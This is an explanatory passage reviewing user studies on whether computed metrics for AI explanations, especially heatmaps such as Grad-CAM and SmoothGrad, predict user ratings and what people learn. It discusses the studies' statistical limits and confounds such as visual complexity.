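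Researchers often report several metrics together, in the hope that each supplies something the others miss. To test this, Liedeker and colleagues tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven, 127 in all, using five kinds of statistical model. They judged each model on explanations it had not been trained on, using

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average rating)

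A perfect model scores 1, and a model worse than the constant guess scores below 0. Linear regression averaged −1.25, so its squared errors were 2.25 times as large as those of the constant guess. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still averaged −0.47. Satisfaction with the heart disease explanations was easier to predict, but even there the best score was 0.33, from a combination of three metrics. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

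This failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model learned from only 20 to 24 explanations with up to seven inputs, and a model will tend to fit noise under those conditions. The study was also limited in testing individual correlations within each dataset, since it had a good chance of detecting only those of 0.5 or more. The researchers argue that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use anyway, which is reasonable if the metric is meant to replace users.

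The ratings are also an imperfect standard for testing the metrics. Participants agreed little with one another, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable. If half the variation in the averages were noise, a metric that predicted the other half perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71. The explanations also received similar combined scores, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, so there was little difference to predict. One of the five questions was about the accuracy of the model's prediction, so the combined score partly reflects the quality of the model rather than the explanation.

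Most importantly, nobody in this study had to use an explanation. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, so a metric that doesn't match ratings could still predict what people learn.

### Heatmaps that differ in more than correctness

Colin and colleagues measured what people learned, using image classifiers and six heatmap methods. One of their tasks repeats Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies but adds a group that saw no explanations. Participants looked at 15 images with the classifier's answers, in three batches of five. After each batch, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images shown without heatmaps. The other two tasks were to tell leaves of one plant family from those of another, and pictures of kit foxes from pictures of red foxes.

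The first row of the table shows the accuracy of people who had no explanation, averaged over the three tests. The other rows show each group's accuracy divided by that figure, so 1.10 means the group was 10% more accurate.

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
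| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignored the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves and huskies, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. The researchers then scored every method with a deletion test and found no clear link to these results. If anything, the methods with better deletion scores were less useful. But with six methods per task, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link in either direction.

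Testing more methods would not settle how much correctness contributes, because their heatmaps also differ in appearance. One method might identify the right pixels but scatter them as specks over the whole animal, while a less accurate method marks a single clean patch. If people learn more from the patch, correctness may still have helped them, but less than the tidier picture did. Colin and colleagues tried to estimate the visual complexity of the heatmaps from how well they compress as JPEG files. Simpler heatmaps were more useful in the task with wolves and huskies, but the link was weak or absent in the other tasks.

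Researchers could give all the heatmaps the same smoothness and number of patches before showing them to participants. Colin and colleagues oppose such adjustments, arguing that complexity is a real property of a method and that hiding it would make the comparison unfair. They are right if the aim is to choose a method to use. But to find out whether correctness itself affects user results, researchers have to equalise the heatmaps, as Baer and colleagues did.

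In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen dropped three methods, including SHAP, after a pilot study because the methods' heatmaps looked too noisy to be useful. In the main study, 320 lay participants judged whether an AI had labelled a photograph correctly. All of them saw the photograph with the AI's label and confidence, and most groups also saw a heatmap or similar photographs.

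Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy on each image with three computed scores for its heatmap. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday objects, and correlations for the other combinations of method and dataset ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Each correlation covers heatmaps from a single method, so differences in style between methods cannot explain why the correlations are weak. Noise might partly explain it, since some heatmaps had only two viewers.

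All three scores are higher when the heatmap overlaps more with a box that a person drew around the object, so they do not measure correctness either. A correct heatmap for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would fall largely outside the box and score badly. The low correlations are therefore evidence against using the boxes as a proxy, but we can learn little from them about deletion tests.

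Another comparison in the same study bears more directly on correctness, because one group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph and has no access to the classifier. On everyday objects, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM users and 73.9% for Extremal Perturbation users, and the differences could be due to chance. On dog breeds, the group did significantly better than the Extremal Perturbation users, at 61.7% against 56.7%. Participants could judge the label by looking at the photograph, without knowing how the classifier worked, so a task of this kind cannot show much about the value of a correct explanation.

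The measures can also disagree about which method is best. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kares and colleagues that compared three heatmap methods and got different results from self-reports, objective tests of understanding and computed metrics.

In Colin and colleagues' study, the computed measure that correlated most closely with the heatmaps' usefulness was an estimate of how alike two pieces of an image look to people. The researchers applied it to the regions that the heatmaps marked in each class and found that the more alike these regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. The fox images scored high on similarity for every heatmap method. A heatmap may mark the ears of both foxes, but it cannot show whether the classifier responds to a narrow ear or a broad one.

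The researchers proposed this explanation after heatmaps had failed on the foxes, and the three tasks differ in many other ways. A fairer test would be to calculate the similarity for new pairs of classes and predict where heatmaps will fail before recruiting participants. If the prediction held, designers could use the score to decide which cases need a different kind of explanation. In the fox task, a heatmap redrawn in clearer colours would still mark the same ears, but a caption naming the ear's shape would add the missing information.
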